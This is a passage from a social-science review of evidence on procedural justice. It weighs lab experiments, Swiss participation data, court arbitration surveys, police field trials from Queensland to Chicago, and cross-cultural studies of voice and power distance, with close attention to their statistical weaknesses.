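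The 276 participants, all students at Brown University, played in groups of four, paired with a different member at random each round. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. A player who defected on a cooperative partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10, so defecting always earned more. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player could expect to earn more by cooperating only if she was at least 94 percent sure that her partner would cooperate too.

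The computer then randomly chose whether to count the votes. If they were not counted, it also randomly chose whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it. This let the researchers compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round afterwards.

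| Student's own vote and the rule | Group's vote decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine, and got it | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine, and got it | 41% | 42% |
| Voted for the fine, and did not get it | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against the fine, and did not get it | 15% | 4% |

Overall, 72 percent of students cooperated under a fine that their group adopted, and 50 percent under one that the computer imposed. Part of that gap arises because groups that adopted the fine contained more people who wanted it. But among students who had voted for the fine, the gap was 24 points, and selection cannot explain it. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation about 40 percent more when the group chose it.

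At first, students who had voted against the fine cooperated equally often whether or not the group had chosen it. These are the people a government would most want a democratic procedure to win over. Only 17 of them had lost a vote that counted, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In some later rounds they cooperated more if the group had chosen the fine, but the researchers think this was partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners.

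The experiment also doesn't show that anyone valued the vote for itself. A student might cooperate after a successful vote just because she expects the others to, since cooperating pays only with a partner who is almost sure to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that what the result revealed about the other voters does not explain the effect. But they also suggest that a vote can make cooperation the obvious choice for everyone, and this would work even if nobody cared about democracy.

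*The Democracy Effect* offers some support for an explanation based on expectations. It applies a new statistical method to the 2010 data and confirms that the vote increased cooperation. In a new experiment, where participants did real work and their pay did not depend on how hard others worked, voting had no detectable effect. If people worked harder under a rule just because they had a say in it, the effect should have appeared in both experiments. The tasks differed in other ways too, so an experiment that changed only whether pay depended on others would be a better test.

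### Swiss voters and their foreign neighbours

The laboratory studies involve small sums and last about an hour. Switzerland offers evidence from daily life, because its cantons differ in how easily citizens can launch initiatives and referendums. Frey and Stutzer (*Beyond outcomes*, 2005) treat political participation as a source of procedural utility and measure that utility by reported satisfaction.

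People in cantons with more direct democracy might be happier because the cantons are better governed. To account for this, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same local government but cannot vote. If the benefit came entirely from better government, both groups should gain about equally. Any additional gain among citizens could come from having a say.

The study used more than 6,000 interviews and controlled for income, employment and personal characteristics. Stronger participation rights were associated with higher life satisfaction among both citizens and foreigners, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. If foreigners' gain measures the value of better government, about two-thirds of citizens' gain is procedural utility.

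The conclusion depends on that condition, which may not hold. Politicians who face frequent referendums have reason to please people who can vote in them, so citizens may get more of the policies they want as well as more say. Foreigners may also feel their exclusion more keenly where voting matters more, which would widen the gap without making citizens any happier. Finally, the rights were not assigned at random. Direct democracy is generally stronger in German-speaking cantons than in French-speaking ones, and local culture may affect citizens' and foreigners' answers to different degrees.

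Satisfaction ratings are also hard to compare because people may use the scale differently in different languages, so a small difference in the average could reflect how they talk about their lives rather than how satisfied they are. Economists sometimes convert such differences into money by asking how much extra income would raise satisfaction by the same amount. But if the survey understates the effect of income, the price it gives for a vote will be too high. The study shows at most that people benefit from having a say. It can't show what they would sacrifice for one, because the Swiss residents didn't give up anything for their rights.

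### Why New Jersey's litigants wanted a hearing

New Jersey's arbitration programme comes closer to a real choice, because litigants could settle privately and many went to a hearing instead. Arbitration was compulsory for eligible suits, but anyone who disliked the award could demand a trial. MacCoun reports that the trial rate did not change significantly, since few cases had gone to trial before the programme. Most of the people who used the new hearings would otherwise have settled.

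In surveys, litigants said arbitration gave them what they had wanted from a trial: a chance to present their case, a dignified hearing and a verdict on the merits. Settlement between lawyers offered none of these.

But a hearing also has a practical use. A plaintiff who waits for the arbitrator gets an outside estimate of what her case is worth and can reject it if it is too low. She might therefore turn down an early settlement even if she doesn't want to tell her story. Lawyers, who advise on settlements, may also have found a short hearing an easy way to persuade a stubborn client.

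The surveys are some evidence against a purely financial explanation, because both plaintiffs and defendants put telling their side ahead of winning. A hearing that raises the payment to one side costs the other side money, so they could not both have been right to expect a better award. They could both have been too optimistic, though, or have hoped for something cheaper than a trial. MacCoun acknowledges that "talk is cheap" in such interviews, because people may say that winning didn't matter much in order to look like good sports. Surveys that ask people to choose between AI hiring systems have the same limitation.

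The stakes were higher in the arbitration cases that Lind and colleagues studied in 1993, where perceived fairness predicted whether litigants accepted the award. Frey and colleagues note that some of the disputes involved as much as $800,000, and the litigants included companies. But accepting an award also saves the cost of a trial, so we cannot tell from these decisions how much money anyone gave up because the hearing was fair.

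People seem to weigh the cost of a procedure against what is at stake. In a 1988 survey by MacCoun and Tyler, citizens strongly preferred the traditional jury of 12, which must be unanimous, and thought it was fairer and more accurate than a judge or a smaller jury. But for a trivial case such as shoplifting, they were content with a judge or a small jury that did not have to be unanimous.

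## Vignettes against field trials: what changes when the procedure is real

Much of the evidence on how people react to unwelcome decisions comes from readers of invented stories and students playing for small stakes. Policing has given researchers the best chance to check these findings, because officers deal with thousands of people in much the same way and a force can tell some officers to act differently. Trials with real officers, drivers and residents have tested parts of Tyler's theory that fair treatment leads to perceived fairness, then to legitimacy, and then to obeying the law.

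### A mugging on paper

A vignette can exaggerate the effect of a procedure. The story is short, so the reader knows little beyond how the official behaved, whereas a driver in a real traffic stop may also be late for work and have held an opinion of the police for years. The reader also has nothing at stake and has to predict her own reaction. People can be poor at this, like the allocators who overestimated how much a fair procedure would affect other people's happiness. But a vignette can also understate an effect, because reading about an insult is milder than being insulted.

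In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, Kyprianides and Bradford (2025) asked 300 UK adults to read about Emily, who has called the police after a mugging. In one version the officers treat her fairly, and in the other they don't. Participants then rated the encounter and the police in general on five-point scales. The last column of the table shows each gap divided by the standard deviation.

| Average rating | Fair officers | Unfair officers | Gap in standard deviations |
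|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the officers' conduct | 4.62 | 2.59 | 3.6 |
| Trust in the police | 3.70 | 3.01 | 0.7 |
| Legitimacy of the police | 3.28 | 2.80 | 0.5 |
| Identification with the police | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.5 |

The first row is a *manipulation check*, which tests whether participants noticed the difference between the two versions. They clearly did, but a gap of 3.6 standard deviations mainly shows that the researchers wrote one story about fair officers and another about unfair ones. It doesn't show that a police force could change perceptions this much, or that anyone would act differently as a result.

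The gaps in trust and legitimacy are more relevant to the theory and much smaller. Kyprianides and Bradford report that the version people read explained 10 percent of the variation in both legitimacy and identification, but their test statistics imply about 5 and 3 percent. The gaps could still overstate a lasting effect, because participants gave their opinion of the police just after answering dozens of questions about how the encounter had affected Emily. The study also lacked a group that read a neutral story or no story, so the fair officers may have raised trust, the unfair ones may have lowered it, or both.

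The study shows that people react to how the police treat a stranger, even when their own standing isn't at stake. Participants who thought the officers had harmed Emily's mental health also trusted the police less. However, participants may also have cared about the result. When they imagined being Emily, their satisfaction with how the police had dealt with the case averaged 4.64 after the fair version and 1.67 after the unfair one. Some of them may have assumed that rude officers would also do less to catch the mugger.

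### Sixty roadblocks in Queensland

The first randomized field trial of the theory in policing took place at roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, where traffic police breathalysed drivers at random. The roadblocks were near bars and at highway exits. The usual stop took about 20 seconds, which left officers little time to be fair or unfair.

Between December 2009 and June 2010, Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues randomly assigned 60 of these operations to the usual procedure or to a longer script. *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, a US government database of program evaluations, describes the script. Officers told drivers that the stop was random (neutrality), explained their concern about people hurting themselves or others (trustworthy motives), asked for views on preventing crime (voice), and thanked them at the end (respect). The officers had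 a ten-minute briefing before each shift, and a supervisor checked that they followed the script.

Every driver in the trial received a survey to post back. The researchers handed out 21,000 and analysed 2,746, which came from about 12 percent of the drivers who heard the script and 14 percent of the rest.

| Result | Script | Usual stop |
|---|---|---|
| Said the stop had changed their views on the police | 17.4% | 12.5% |
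| Said it had changed their views on drinking and driving | 18% | 15% |

Drivers who heard the script also rated the stop as fairer. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) report effect sizes of 0.18 standard deviations for satisfaction with the police and 0.07 for compliance in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*. The compliance figure relies on drivers' own reports of whether they did what the officer told them. Few people refuse a breath test, so the script probably had little room to increase compliance.

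Three problems complicate the percentages in the table. The researchers asked drivers only whether their views had changed, so some of the 17.4 percent may have come to think worse of the police. The script also included information about road deaths, which could change someone's mind about drink-driving regardless of how fairly the police treated them. Finally, the researchers assigned whole roadblocks but used statistical tests that treat drivers as independent. If drivers at the same roadblock tended to answer alike, the differences are less certain than the reported significance suggests.

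In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013), Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues used the trial to study whether one stop affects how people see the police in general. They concluded that it does, and that drivers' opinions of the stop shape their broader opinions. Random assignment supports only the first conclusion. Drivers gave their opinions of the stop and of the police on the same form, so the link between the two has the same weakness as in Tyler's surveys.

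Officers found it exhausting to follow the fair-process script at 300 stops, which took up the whole of a four-hour operation. A force that adopted the script everywhere might have to test fewer drivers.

### The Scottish replication

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, set out to repeat the Queensland trial during Police Scotland's road safety campaign of December 2013 and January 2014. Scottish police may not breath-test drivers at random, so their stops varied more than those in Queensland and included checks of lights and tyres. Officers thought a fixed script would be too rigid, so the researchers gave them a list of key messages to work into each conversation and a leaflet to hand out.

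The researchers sorted the country's 20 road policing units into matched pairs, assigned the messages to one unit in each pair, and surveyed drivers before and after the change. Drivers returned 816 of the 12,431 questionnaires. The table shows how average ratings changed, with slight differences due to rounding.

| Rating of the stop | Change in units without the messages | Change in units with them | Difference |
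|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the officers | +0.13 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Satisfaction | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Fairness ratings rose in the units that carried on as usual and stayed roughly the same in the units that tried to be fairer. Trying to be fairer had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy, although all seven estimated effects in the trial were negative.

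MacQueen and Bradford suggest several possible reasons for the Scottish result. The messages may have kept drivers waiting too long, or made officers sound as if they were reading from a form. Officers may also have felt pressure to perform. Before the trial, the researchers had watched Scottish officers explain each stop, reassure nervous drivers and adapt to the person in front of them, so the messages had less room to improve stops than in Queensland. At least 80 percent of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop. The survey didn't ask how long the stop had taken, and nothing else in the data shows which explanation is right.

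They also conclude "with some certainty" that something in the intervention held ratings down, which seems too strong. It is safer to say only that the messages did not help. The effects on fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 95 percent interval for the fairness result runs from about −0.4 to just above zero. With 20 units, one or two could account for much of the difference, and in one unit the response rate fell from 41.7 to 11.8 percent between the two surveys.

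The Scottish trial is therefore a poor test of whether perceived fairness builds legitimacy, because the intervention never raised perceived fairness. It is more useful as a warning to police managers that giving officers a list of respectful things to say doesn't make them respectful, and might hinder those who already are.

### Speeding drivers in Adana and doorsteps in New Haven

Nusret Sahin, Anthony Braga and colleagues ran another version in Adana, Turkey, published in 2017. The drivers there had been speeding, whereas most of those in Queensland had done nothing wrong. The procedurally just protocol improved drivers' opinions of how officers had handled the stop but had little effect on their opinions of the police in general, which makes sense because one polite officer is weak evidence about a whole police force.

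A 2019 trial in New Haven, Connecticut, is the main exception. Kyle Peyton, Michael Sierra-Arévalo and David Rand had uniformed officers knock on residents' doors, introduce themselves and have a short, friendly conversation. Afterwards, visited residents had better attitudes toward the police, including more belief in their legitimacy and more willingness to cooperate. The improvement lasted at least 21 days.

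The officers who visited residents in New Haven weren't deciding anything, such as whether to issue a ticket or give a breath test, so the trial doesn't show whether a fair procedure reconciles people to a decision. The visits may have worked because the police showed interest in people as members of the town, as Tyler's group-value theory would predict. They may also have worked because a pleasant visit from an officer is unusual, in which case the effect would shrink if the police visited every month. The researchers also relied on what people said about their willingness to cooperate and didn't observe whether they did.

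### Training in Seattle and Chicago

A script covers one kind of encounter, so police departments that want officers to be fairer in every encounter usually rely on training. The training first has to change how officers behave when researchers aren't giving them a script.

In 2018, Emily Owens and colleagues published a trial of light police training in Seattle. Supervisors talked through a recent encounter with officers and tried to treat the officers the way they wanted the officers to treat the public. In the short run, trained officers were less likely to resolve an incident with an arrest. In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna describe the trial as a small pilot with imprecise estimates that suggested fewer complaints.

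In *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers*, Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020) studied a far larger group, 8,480 Chicago police officers who took a one-day course. The department trained officers in groups on different dates, so the researchers could compare those who had already taken the course with those still waiting. They reported that the training reduced complaints by 10 percent and use of force by 6.4 percent over two years. These would be impressive results for a one-day course, if they are correct.

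The original findings turned out to rest on a statistical error. The analysis didn't adjust for large differences in group size. If 10 officers take the course in March and 100 take it in April, the April group will usually draw about ten times as many complaints, even if its members behave no worse. Comparing the groups' totals as if they were the same size can therefore make a difference in numbers look like an effect of training. In the data Roth and Sant'Anna use, the groups who first took the course in a given month ranged from 3 to 575 officers.

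In a correction written with Roth and Sant'Anna, *Revised findings* (2021), the three researchers acknowledged that the problem had inflated the estimates. The new analysis found no significant effect on complaints or on those that investigators upheld, and a borderline effect on use of force. The estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect on each outcome could be close to zero or large enough to matter.

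The effect of the Chicago training is hard to measure, even with thousands of officers and 72 months of records, because most officers get no complaint in a typical month. The results therefore don't show that the training failed. In simulations based on the Chicago data, Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator cut the uncertainty by a factor of 1.4 to 1.85 compared with the method behind the revised findings. A reduction by a factor of 1.85 is like having 3.4 times as many officers.

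Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fairness. An officer who stops fewer people will probably receive fewer complaints, however he behaves, and someone who distrusts the police may not think complaining is worthwhile.

### Forty hours of training in three cities

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested more intensive training in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and measured more of the steps between training and its effects than any earlier study had. They chose 40 high-crime residential street segments in each city and randomly assigned half to officers trained in procedural justice. Fourteen of the 28 officers received this training, which took 40 hours and included role-playing, with a short refresher about three months later. The others had half a day of training on policing high-crime streets.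 Each city's trial lasted nine months.

Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions with the public. Other researchers surveyed residents before and after the trial.

| Measure | Effect of training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Observed fairness of officers' conduct | 0.39 |
| Observed disrespect | −0.51 |
| Residents' view that police are procedurally just | 0.10 (not significant) |
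| Residents' view of police legitimacy on their street | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy in the city | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Residents' view that police harass people on their street | −0.47 |
| Residents' view that police use too much force there | −0.34 |

The first two rows are good evidence that training can change conduct, at least among officers who know an observer is in the car. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. During the nine months, police recorded 14 percent fewer crimes on the trained officers' streets than on the comparison streets.

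Residents' answers are more puzzling, because they reported less harassment and excessive force but didn't think the police were fairer or more legitimate. Perhaps they were responding to the drop in arrests. A resident who sees fewer neighbors handcuffed may report less harassment even if she has never heard how officers speak to people. If so, the trial doesn't separate process from outcome, because people on the trained officers' streets were treated more politely and fewer of them went to jail.

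The result for excessive force is also weaker than it seems, because Weisburd and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. The *p*-value was .032, and an ordinary two-tailed test would give about .064, just above the usual .05 threshold. The harassment result would remain statistically significant under a two-tailed test.

The results for legitimacy don't rule out an effect either. Each group had only about 59 streets, so the margin of error on each estimate was roughly 0.36 standard deviations, and the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Weisburd and colleagues point out that officers outside the project still answered emergency calls on these streets and accounted for roughly 40 to 50 percent of police time there. The survey also covered residents in general, many of whom may never have met a trained officer. In Houston, the pandemic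 forced the researchers to do the final survey by telephone, and they reached only 109 people.

The fall in crime is encouraging but uncertain. It appears in crimes that officers recorded, and officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports. However, the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. Calls from the public fell by 9 percent relative to the comparison streets, which could easily be chance. Neither measure showed a significant difference in the six months afterwards. The gentler approach at least showed no sign of increasing crime, as some critics of police reform had predicted it would.

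### Does fair treatment make people obey the law?

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (who later worked on the three-city trial) argued that nobody had shown that a police force can increase obedience to the law by changing how officers behave. They accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they denied that these correlations prove cause and effect.

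As in the court surveys, people's earlier attitudes could explain the correlations. Lawbreaking could also come first, since people who often break the law may provoke some of the treatment they complain about.

Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough for policy reforms to go ahead, according to the introduction to their exchange in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). He has a point, because the laboratory experiments do show that procedures can change how people react. But most of them measured how people felt about a decision within minutes of hearing it, which is different from measuring whether someone drives drunk six months later.

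The disagreement is partly about how much evidence a reform needs. A police chief considering a week of training in listening and explaining might reasonably go ahead on Tyler's evidence, since the training seems unlikely to do harm and people deserve courtesy anyway. If she justifies the cost by promising less crime, she needs the evidence that Nagin and Telep ask for. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher largely agrees with Nagin and Telep about the evidence, and adds that there is little evidence that fair procedures win more cooperation than fair outcomes do. He thinks even tactics that win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny.

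Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the studies that had appeared since their first article and reached much the same conclusion. The later three-city trial is the best challenge to that conclusion so far, because it did find less recorded crime. But it doesn't support Tyler's explanation, because crime fell without any measurable gain in legitimacy. If the training caused the fall, it probably did so in some other way. Weisburd and colleagues themselves say that their findings do not support the overall model.

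Broader reviews of policing have not filled the gap. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a systematic review from 2023, considers whether procedural justice could offset the harm pedestrian stops do to the people stopped, and finds too few studies to say. AIR's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), a report by the American Institutes for Research on reducing police violence, describes the data supporting specific policies or programs as scant. Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, report an experiment on procedural justice training, but it studies the officers. No trial or meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow people after a fair encounter to see whether they later obey the law.

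### The links that field trials have tested

| Link | Evidence from field trials | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes officers act more fairly | Observers saw fairer and less disrespectful conduct in three cities; Chicago's records are inconclusive | Yes, for intensive training |
| Fairer conduct makes people rate the encounter as fairer | Higher ratings in Queensland and Adana; no gain in Scotland | Usually, but the effects are small |
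| A fairer encounter makes the police more legitimate | Little or no effect in Adana, Scotland and the three cities; a gain in New Haven from visits without any decision | Not for encounters in which police enforce the law |
| Greater legitimacy makes people obey the law | No trial has raised legitimacy and then measured lawbreaking | No |

The third link may be real but too weak for these trials to detect. In the story about Emily, a difference of 3.6 standard deviations in perceived fairness came with a difference of about 0.5 in legitimacy, roughly a seventh as much. The Queensland script improved satisfaction by 0.18. If perceived fairness rose by a similar amount and a seventh of that carried over, legitimacy would rise by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 20,000 drivers in each group, about seven times the number who answered the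 whole survey. The calculation is crude, because the effect of an extreme contrast may not shrink in proportion, but it suggests that a single routine stop is a poor setting for detecting a change in legitimacy.

Testing the chain from end to end would be easier. Police at a roadblock could record number plates, randomly assign the script to some operations, as in Queensland, and compare how many drivers from each group faced a drink-driving charge over the next two years. The results wouldn't depend on the one driver in eight who posts back a survey. They would show whether a fairer stop makes people more likely to obey the law, though not whether legitimacy was the reason.

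## Where culture and group position change the effect

Most of the evidence so far comes from North America and Western Europe. To find out whether it holds elsewhere, researchers have to test whether a fairer process improves people's reactions everywhere, whether the same features, such as a hearing, make a process fair everywhere, and whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in Accra as in Chicago.

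People in different cultures can care equally about fair treatment but disagree about whether it requires a hearing. Suppose a homeowner lives where people expect a wise official to decide without consulting anyone. She may care as much about fair treatment as a homeowner in Chicago does but hardly miss the hearing. Researchers who compared only the two homeowners' reactions to hearings would wrongly conclude that she cares less about fairness.

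### Adversary trials outside the United States

In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* (Lind, Erickson and colleagues, 1978), 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany imagined being the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute and rated four procedures that differed in how much control they gave the disputants. They generally preferred the more adversarial procedures, even in France and West Germany, where courts are mainly inquisitorial. But with about 45 people per country, the study could have missed moderate national differences.

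All four countries are Western. Leung and Lind (1986), in *Procedural Justice and Culture*, asked students in the United States and Hong Kong to choose between adversary and nonadversary procedures. The Americans preferred the adversary procedure, while the Hong Kong students were largely indifferent. Familiarity with adversarial courts doesn't explain this difference well, because Hong Kong was under British rule and had them too.

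Leung and Lind suggest that the Hong Kong students liked the process control but disliked the confrontation that came with it. If so, their indifference came from two opposing reactions, and they may have wanted a say as much as the Americans did. In the dissertation *Cross-Cultural Study of Procedural Fairness and Disputing Behavior*, Hong Kong participants preferred bargaining and mediation to both kinds of trial, which leave disputants less control.

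Kwok Leung reported in 1987 that Chinese and American participants both valued restoring harmony. They differed mainly in which procedure they thought would restore it.

### Power distance and the loss of voice

*Power distance* is how far people accept unequal authority. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced it in 1980 as one of several dimensions on which national cultures differ. People with low power distance expect their superiors to consult them and think it proper to disagree, while those with high power distance prefer a leader who decides alone.

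Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, argued that people resent having no voice mainly when it violates a norm, so they should resent it less in cultures with high power distance. In the first two studies, both vignette experiments, students imagined that their company was going through major changes under a new manager, who either consulted the staff repeatedly or simply announced decisions. They rated how much the manager involved them in decisions and how committed they would feel to the company.

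The table shows how much higher each rating was with the consulting manager. The last column is the gap in commitment divided by the gap in felt involvement, a rough calculation from the published averages. The first pair of samples used five-point scales and the second pair seven-point scales.

| Students | Gap in felt involvement | Gap in commitment | Commitment per point of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
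| United States (136) | 2.46 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| China (118) | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| United States (183) | 4.73 | 1.51 | 0.32 |
| Mexico (114) | 2.63 | 1.01 | 0.38 |

Consultation raised commitment in all four samples, but less in China and Mexico, where students scored higher on power distance. Power distance statistically accounted for the difference between countries. In the comparison with Mexico, the link between power distance and reactions to voice remained significant when the researchers controlled for nationality.

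However, the Chinese and Mexican students also saw less difference between the two managers. For each point of difference in how involved they felt, they reacted at least as strongly as the Americans. They may have cared just as much about being left out but not felt left out by a manager who announced decisions. The Chinese students read the story in English, which could have made the managers seem more alike, but the Mexican students read it in Spanish and showed the same pattern.

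Brockner and colleagues checked this by comparing students by how involved they said they felt. Feeling less involved was still associated with a bigger loss of commitment in the United States than in China, but the difference between the United States and Mexico was no longer significant. This check has its own weakness, because students who already felt committed to the company may have described the manager more generously.

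Their fourth study took place at a single pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China, so differences in nationality could not explain the result. Among employees with low power distance, those who felt they had more say at work were more committed to the company (a correlation of .38) and got somewhat better performance ratings from their supervisors (.21). Among employees with high power distance, both correlations were close to zero. The performance ratings are useful because they came from supervisors rather than from the employees' own questionnaires, but the difference between the two groups on that measure was only marginally significant.

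In all four studies, the interaction between voice and culture or power distance explained only 1 to 4 percent of the variation in people's reactions. Knowing that someone lives in China therefore doesn't help much in predicting how much she will mind not being consulted.

### The same students and two conclusions

The third study in the paper covered 244 students in Germany and 206 in Hong Kong, who each recalled a real dispute. Voice correlated with satisfaction at .70 in Germany and .50 in Hong Kong. This may not be independent support, because many of these students appear to be the same ones Lind and colleagues described in 1997, when they found no significant difference between countries. The universities match, as does the wording of the questions on voice and power distance.

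The two papers analysed different reactions. In the 1997 paper, voice, or having a say, correlated with the perceived fairness of the procedure at .58 in the United States, .55 in Germany and .54 in Hong Kong. Voice seems to have raised perceived fairness about equally in all three places, but it was less closely tied to satisfaction in Hong Kong. This fits the idea that people can agree on what is fair but differ in how much fairness affects their other reactions.

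Lind and colleagues' second study gives some evidence that what makes a process seem fair also varies between cultures. American and Japanese students considered an imaginary dispute over money, and respect was more closely linked to perceived fairness among the Americans.

People who agree that an official should show respect or concern may still disagree about what counts as either. Peter Smith and colleagues found in 1989 that people in Hong Kong and Japan thought it considerate of a supervisor to discuss an absent employee's personal difficulties with the rest of the team, while people in Britain and the United States thought it inconsiderate. Researchers who asked only whether a supervisor had been considerate would miss this difference, because people could answer "yes" about opposite behaviour.

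The features people look for may also depend on their power distance. Someone high in power distance, who likes a strict hierarchy, might care less about voice and more about consistency, Leventhal's criterion that an authority treat everyone alike. *Voice or Consistency* compares the two criteria in two studies and concludes that what people perceive as fair depends on their power distance.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing

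Researchers call a questionnaire *measurement equivalent* when it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a person's answer to a survey question depends on how fair she really thinks a procedure was:

answer = *a* + *b* × perceived fairness

Here *a* is where people's answers start on the scale, and *b* is how far they move when opinion changes by one point. Suppose a hearing raises perceived fairness by two points in each of two countries. If *b* is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, answers rise by two points in the first and one in the second. The hearing will look half as effective in the second country, even though it improved opinions equally in both.

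Researchers therefore need *b* to be the same in both countries to compare the effects of a hearing, and both *a* and *b* to be the same to compare average ratings. Before testing either, they have to check that the questions meant to measure one thing correlate with each other in both countries.

Lind and colleagues measured neutrality by asking whether the facts had been represented accurately and whether the issues had been brought into the open. German and American students tended to answer the two questions alike, but Hong Kong students did so less. The researchers suspect that people who prefer an indirect approach to conflict don't see openness as the way to get at the facts. They sensibly dropped the question about openness, but with only one question left, they could no longer check whether their measure of neutrality was consistent.

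The researchers had also used *back-translation*, in which someone translates the questionnaire back into the original language to expose mistakes, and had found no substantial differences in meaning. This method can catch a wrong word, but it can't detect differences in which ideas people connect.

Power distance is also hard to measure. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, reflects how consistently people answer a scale's related questions. In the comparison between China and the United States, the power distance scale had a reliability of only .26 within each country. It reached .66 when the researchers pooled the countries, because Chinese students scored higher overall. The scale therefore mostly separated Chinese students from American ones and was a poor measure of differences between individuals within either country. The Mexican study is more convincing on this point because its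 scale had a reliability above .70 in both countries.

Few cross-national studies of fairness at work test for equivalence. Most compare just two countries, usually China and the United States, and many don't measure cultural values at all. They find a difference between countries, then attribute it to power distance or collectivism. But countries also differ in wealth, law and much else, so such studies cannot show which difference is responsible.

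### Police in Accra and Lahore

Tyler's account of policing faces a harder test where people cannot count on the police to be competent or honest. For *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana*, Tankebe (2009) surveyed Accra residents using Tyler and Jason Sunshine's legitimacy scale, which combines trust in the police with a feeling of obligation to obey them. The two were not significantly related in Accra, so adding them together made little sense.

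Someone who doesn't trust an officer may still feel she has to obey him because refusing is dangerous. Tankebe argues that researchers should ask why people consent before they treat a sense of obligation as a sign of legitimacy. His advice applies to American surveys too, since fear may lead some Americans to say they should obey the police.

Tankebe's results on cooperation also differ from Tyler's. Accra residents' willingness to cooperate depended on practical concerns, such as how effective they thought the police were. Fairness still seemed to matter, though. In another Accra study, Tankebe found that trust in the police, which partly reflected fair treatment, predicted views on vigilante violence, while perceived effectiveness did not.

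Jackson, Asif and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption and Police Legitimacy in Lahore, Pakistan*, surveyed a probability sample of adults in a city where police corruption was widespread. Their findings suggest that police legitimacy there may depend on whether officers control crime and avoid corruption, as well as on fair procedures. They attribute this to the police not having yet established a minimum of effectiveness and integrity.

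This explanation can hold even if people in Lahore and Chicago want the same things from the police. If nearly everyone in a city can expect the police to come when called, differences in effectiveness will be small and won't predict much. Effectiveness will predict more in a city where many people can't expect that.

Classifying corruption as an outcome is also debatable. A driver who pays a bribe loses money, but the officer has also failed to be neutral, which is part of procedural fairness. An analysis that separates corruption from fairness may therefore understate how much people in Lahore care about process.

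Studying people who have moved abroad can help separate the effect of culture from that of the local police. *Procedural Justice, Obligation to Obey, and Cooperation with Police* surveyed Ghanaian immigrants about the police in their new country. Those who thought the police acted fairly felt more obliged to obey and were more willing to cooperate. Perceived effectiveness did not affect their sense of obligation, but it was the strongest influence on cooperation. Their views of the police in Ghana affected neither. The results suggest that the local police matter a good deal, although people who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

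### Defendants with a non-Western background

Group position can also matter within a country. Before their Utrecht vignette experiment about a fine, Lisa Ansems, Kees van den Bos and Elaine Mak surveyed 198 real defendants for *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* (2021). The defendants answered just after their hearings in minor criminal cases at a Dutch court, and about four in five had received a sanction. The researchers based their fairness questions on earlier interviews with defendants there, so the questions were more likely to cover what these defendants cared about.

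Ansems and colleagues found no sign that a fair hearing helped less among people who often experienced discrimination. They had thought it might, because a fair hearing would leave these people no excuse for a bad result. The table gives standardized coefficients for perceived fairness without the defendants' judgments of the outcome, then for the two together.

| Reaction | Fairness, outcome judgments left out | Fairness, outcome judgments included | Outcome judgments |
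|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in judges | .50 | .37 | .22 |
| Wish to protest | −.45 | −.15 | −.50 |
| Self-esteem | .22 | .18 (not significant) | .08 (not significant) |

Perceived fairness predicted trust better than outcomes did, as in the other court surveys, but the wish to protest depended much more on the outcome. Opinions of the hearing and of the outcome can influence each other, so the −.15 is only a rough estimate.

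Neither experience of discrimination nor judgments of the outcome significantly changed the links between fairness and the other reactions. With about 190 defendants in the analyses, the study could have missed a weak interaction. Most of these defendants reported experiencing discrimination less than a few times a year, so the results may not apply to people who face it every week.

Defendants who reported more discrimination trusted judges less and were more inclined to protest, even when they rated their hearings as fair as others did. A courteous judge may therefore improve a defendant's opinion of the courts without making up for discrimination by other people.

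The study had no comparison group of defendants without a migration background, so it cannot show whether the two groups react alike. Ansems and colleagues cite other studies in which ethnic minorities reacted as favorably to fair treatment as majorities did.

### Discrimination, identification and deference

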